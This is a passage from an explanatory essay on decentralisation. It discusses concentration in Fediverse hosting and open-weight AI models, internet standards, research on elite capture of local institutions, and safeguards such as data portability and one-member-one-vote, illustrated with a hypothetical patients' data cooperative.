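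Mastodon's servers depend less on any one supplier, although the result changes depending on whether one counts servers or users. A Fediverse user who posts as ricci found 24 per cent of 2,650 servers behind Cloudflare and 14 per cent at the German company Hetzner. In January 2024, the blogger benjojo had counted users instead, and reportedly found more than half of them on Hetzner's machines.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) similarly argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone will not spread power in the AI industry and may even strengthen the leading firms. Releasing a model lets others reuse and adapt it, but building a rival still takes large amounts of compute, data and labelling work, which only a few companies can pay for. Developers also rely on software tools that large companies created, such as Meta's PyTorch, and those companies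 benefit when outsiders improve the tools for free.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have improved a great deal since then. The best in 2026 are Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed models. A hospital whose supplier raises its prices can now switch to an open model without losing much quality, and choose among competing companies that run it.

Widder, Whittaker and West's argument still holds for hardware. A model with 535 billion parameters, the size the Marin project is training, needs about 535 gigabytes of fast memory if each parameter takes one byte. The best graphics cards for home computers have 32 gigabytes, so a user would need 17 of them and would probably rent from a data centre instead. Training costs far more, and scattered machines cannot yet match the largest clusters. Open-weight models give more people access and weaken suppliers'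 power over prices, but a few developers still decide what the next model will be and whether to release it.

### What internet standards can do

In RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), the engineer Mark Nottingham asked to what extent better technical rules could prevent concentration. Internet engineers publish standards and advice in documents called RFCs. Nottingham calls a function centralised when one party or a small group can exclusively observe, control or profit from it. Crowcroft and Nakib wrote their essay on public infrastructure partly in response to RFC 9518.

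Nottingham argues that standards cannot overcome strong economic incentives, and that companies may ignore a standard or adopt only the parts they like. The chat standard XMPP allows people on different services to message one another, as they can by e-mail. Several of the largest services that adopted it did not allow this, so their users could only message people on the same service.

Standards can still make it easier to leave a provider by specifying how a user's data and contacts move to another. They can also limit what intermediaries learn, for example through encryption, and offer an open alternative where only a proprietary service exists. Whether companies accept these constraints often depends on competition law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for instance, requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that ask for it, and a technical standard can specify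 how.

### Capture within communities

Elite capture happens when a small, well-placed group takes control of an institution meant to serve all its members. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee (2000) asked in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* whether local governments are more vulnerable to it than national ones. In their model, two parties compete for votes. Informed voters judge the parties by their policies, while campaign spending sways uninformed voters. A wealthy group offers to fund campaigns in return for favourable policies.

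Suppose a village has 80 poor voters and 20 rich ones. If 70 of the poor follow policy closely, a party that takes the rich group's money can win at most 10 poor votes with it and may lose 70. If only 20 follow policy closely, the money can win 60 votes and may lose 20, so both parties have good reason to accept it.

Whether local government is more prone to capture by the rich than central government depends on how well informed poor people are at each level, how unequal the community is, how well the rich act together and how hard the parties compete. Villages may have fewer journalists and a close-knit group of landowners, but some are fairly equal, and their residents know their politicians well. Bardhan and Mookherjee expect decentralisation to increase capture in very unequal places and reduce it in more equal ones.

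In Bangladesh, the government gave food to poor families who kept their children in school, and let local committees choose the families. Galasso and Ravallion (2005) found in *Decentralized Targeting of an Antipoverty Program* that villages with more unequal landholdings did worse at reaching the poor.

In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2013), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested elite capture in Indonesia by varying how much influence local leaders had over which families received a welfare payment. They found that formal office-holders and their relatives were somewhat more likely to receive some benefits. However, these people were few and only about 9 per cent richer than their neighbours, so eliminating capture would have raised the programmes' benefit to society by less than 1 per cent.

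Capture was much worse in Uganda. Reinikka and Svensson (2004) report in *Local Capture* that between 1991 and 1995 primary schools received on average only 13 per cent of a government grant meant for them, because local officials and politicians kept most of the rest. After the government began publishing the payments in newspapers, the share that went missing fell from about 80 per cent in 1995 to less than 20 per cent in 2001. Better information is one of the conditions that Bardhan and Mookherjee's model identifies, and the fall in Uganda is the strongest sign that capture can be reduced without moving the decisions elsewhere.

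### The patients' cooperative

The cooperative in the hospital example gives each of its 40,000 members one vote, so it gets the perfect scores in the last row of the table above. Suppose 30,000 members live in poorer districts and 10,000 in richer ones, and the assembly has to choose between follow-up care in the poorer districts and a faster booking service for the richer ones. Poorer members have less free time, so 1 per cent of them vote, compared with 4 per cent of richer members. The booking service wins by 400 votes to 300, with the support of 1 per cent of the membership.

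No one has broken a rule or bought a vote. An outside company could make things worse by funding publicity for board candidates who would drop the requirement to supply all ten hospitals at an affordable price. Most members would hear little about it, since a cooperative of this size is unlikely to have an opposition party or reporters. Both watch a national health agency, so on Bardhan and Mookherjee's reasoning it may be harder to capture than an unequal cooperative with badly informed members. A cooperative of people who share one serious disease would probably resist capture better, because its members have similar interests and strong reasons to pay attention.

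A minimum turnout of 10 per cent would have stopped this decision, but it might also stop every other one, as quorums do in the 11 blockchain organisations that cannot reach them. If the cooperative drew 100 members by lot and paid them for their time, the poorer districts would have about 75 seats. The company could still lobby those 100 members, so the cooperative would also have to publish its contracts and the candidates' sources of money.

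### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Defenders of decentralisation can answer that members may leave an organisation that someone has captured, which works better if they can take their data with them. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that people who move between Bluesky hosts keep all their posts and followers, while those who move between Mastodon servers lose some data. According to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), if Bluesky's company turned against its users, they could move to new hosts and carry on in a copy of the app. The newsletter *Bluesky Report* describes a few people who already use the network without any of the company's machines. Nobody has yet tested whether millions could do this quickly, or established who would pay for the copy.

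The best evidence that portability restrains a powerful company comes from toll-free calling in the United States. Until May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free provider lost its number. Viard (2007) found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* that AT&T cut its profit margins on these services as the date for portable numbers approached. The threat of leaving therefore helped customers who stayed. But those customers could move to rival providers, whereas most patients have no second data cooperative to join.

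Some evidence also supports one member, one vote. In 2022 the Swiss retailer Migros asked its members whether its shops should end their long-standing ban on selling alcohol. About 630,000 people voted, 29 per cent of those entitled to, and all ten regional cooperatives kept the ban. Large memberships can therefore decide simple, familiar questions. A licence for medical scans is harder to judge, and Migros members do not vote on most of the company's business. Equal votes at least prevent a small group from winning through the size of its holdings, as Humpy's group did at Compound.

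Partial decentralisation can also limit abuse, even when a few operators hold most of the control. Michigan's faulty fraud-detection system could not accuse claimants in other states. When the far-right network Gab adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, nobody could shut it down, but many servers blocked it so that their users would not see its posts. The largest Mastodon server had fewer than a quarter of the Fediverse's active users in 2024, so its owner could not impose new rules on the rest, whereas Meta can change the rules for everyone on Facebook at once.
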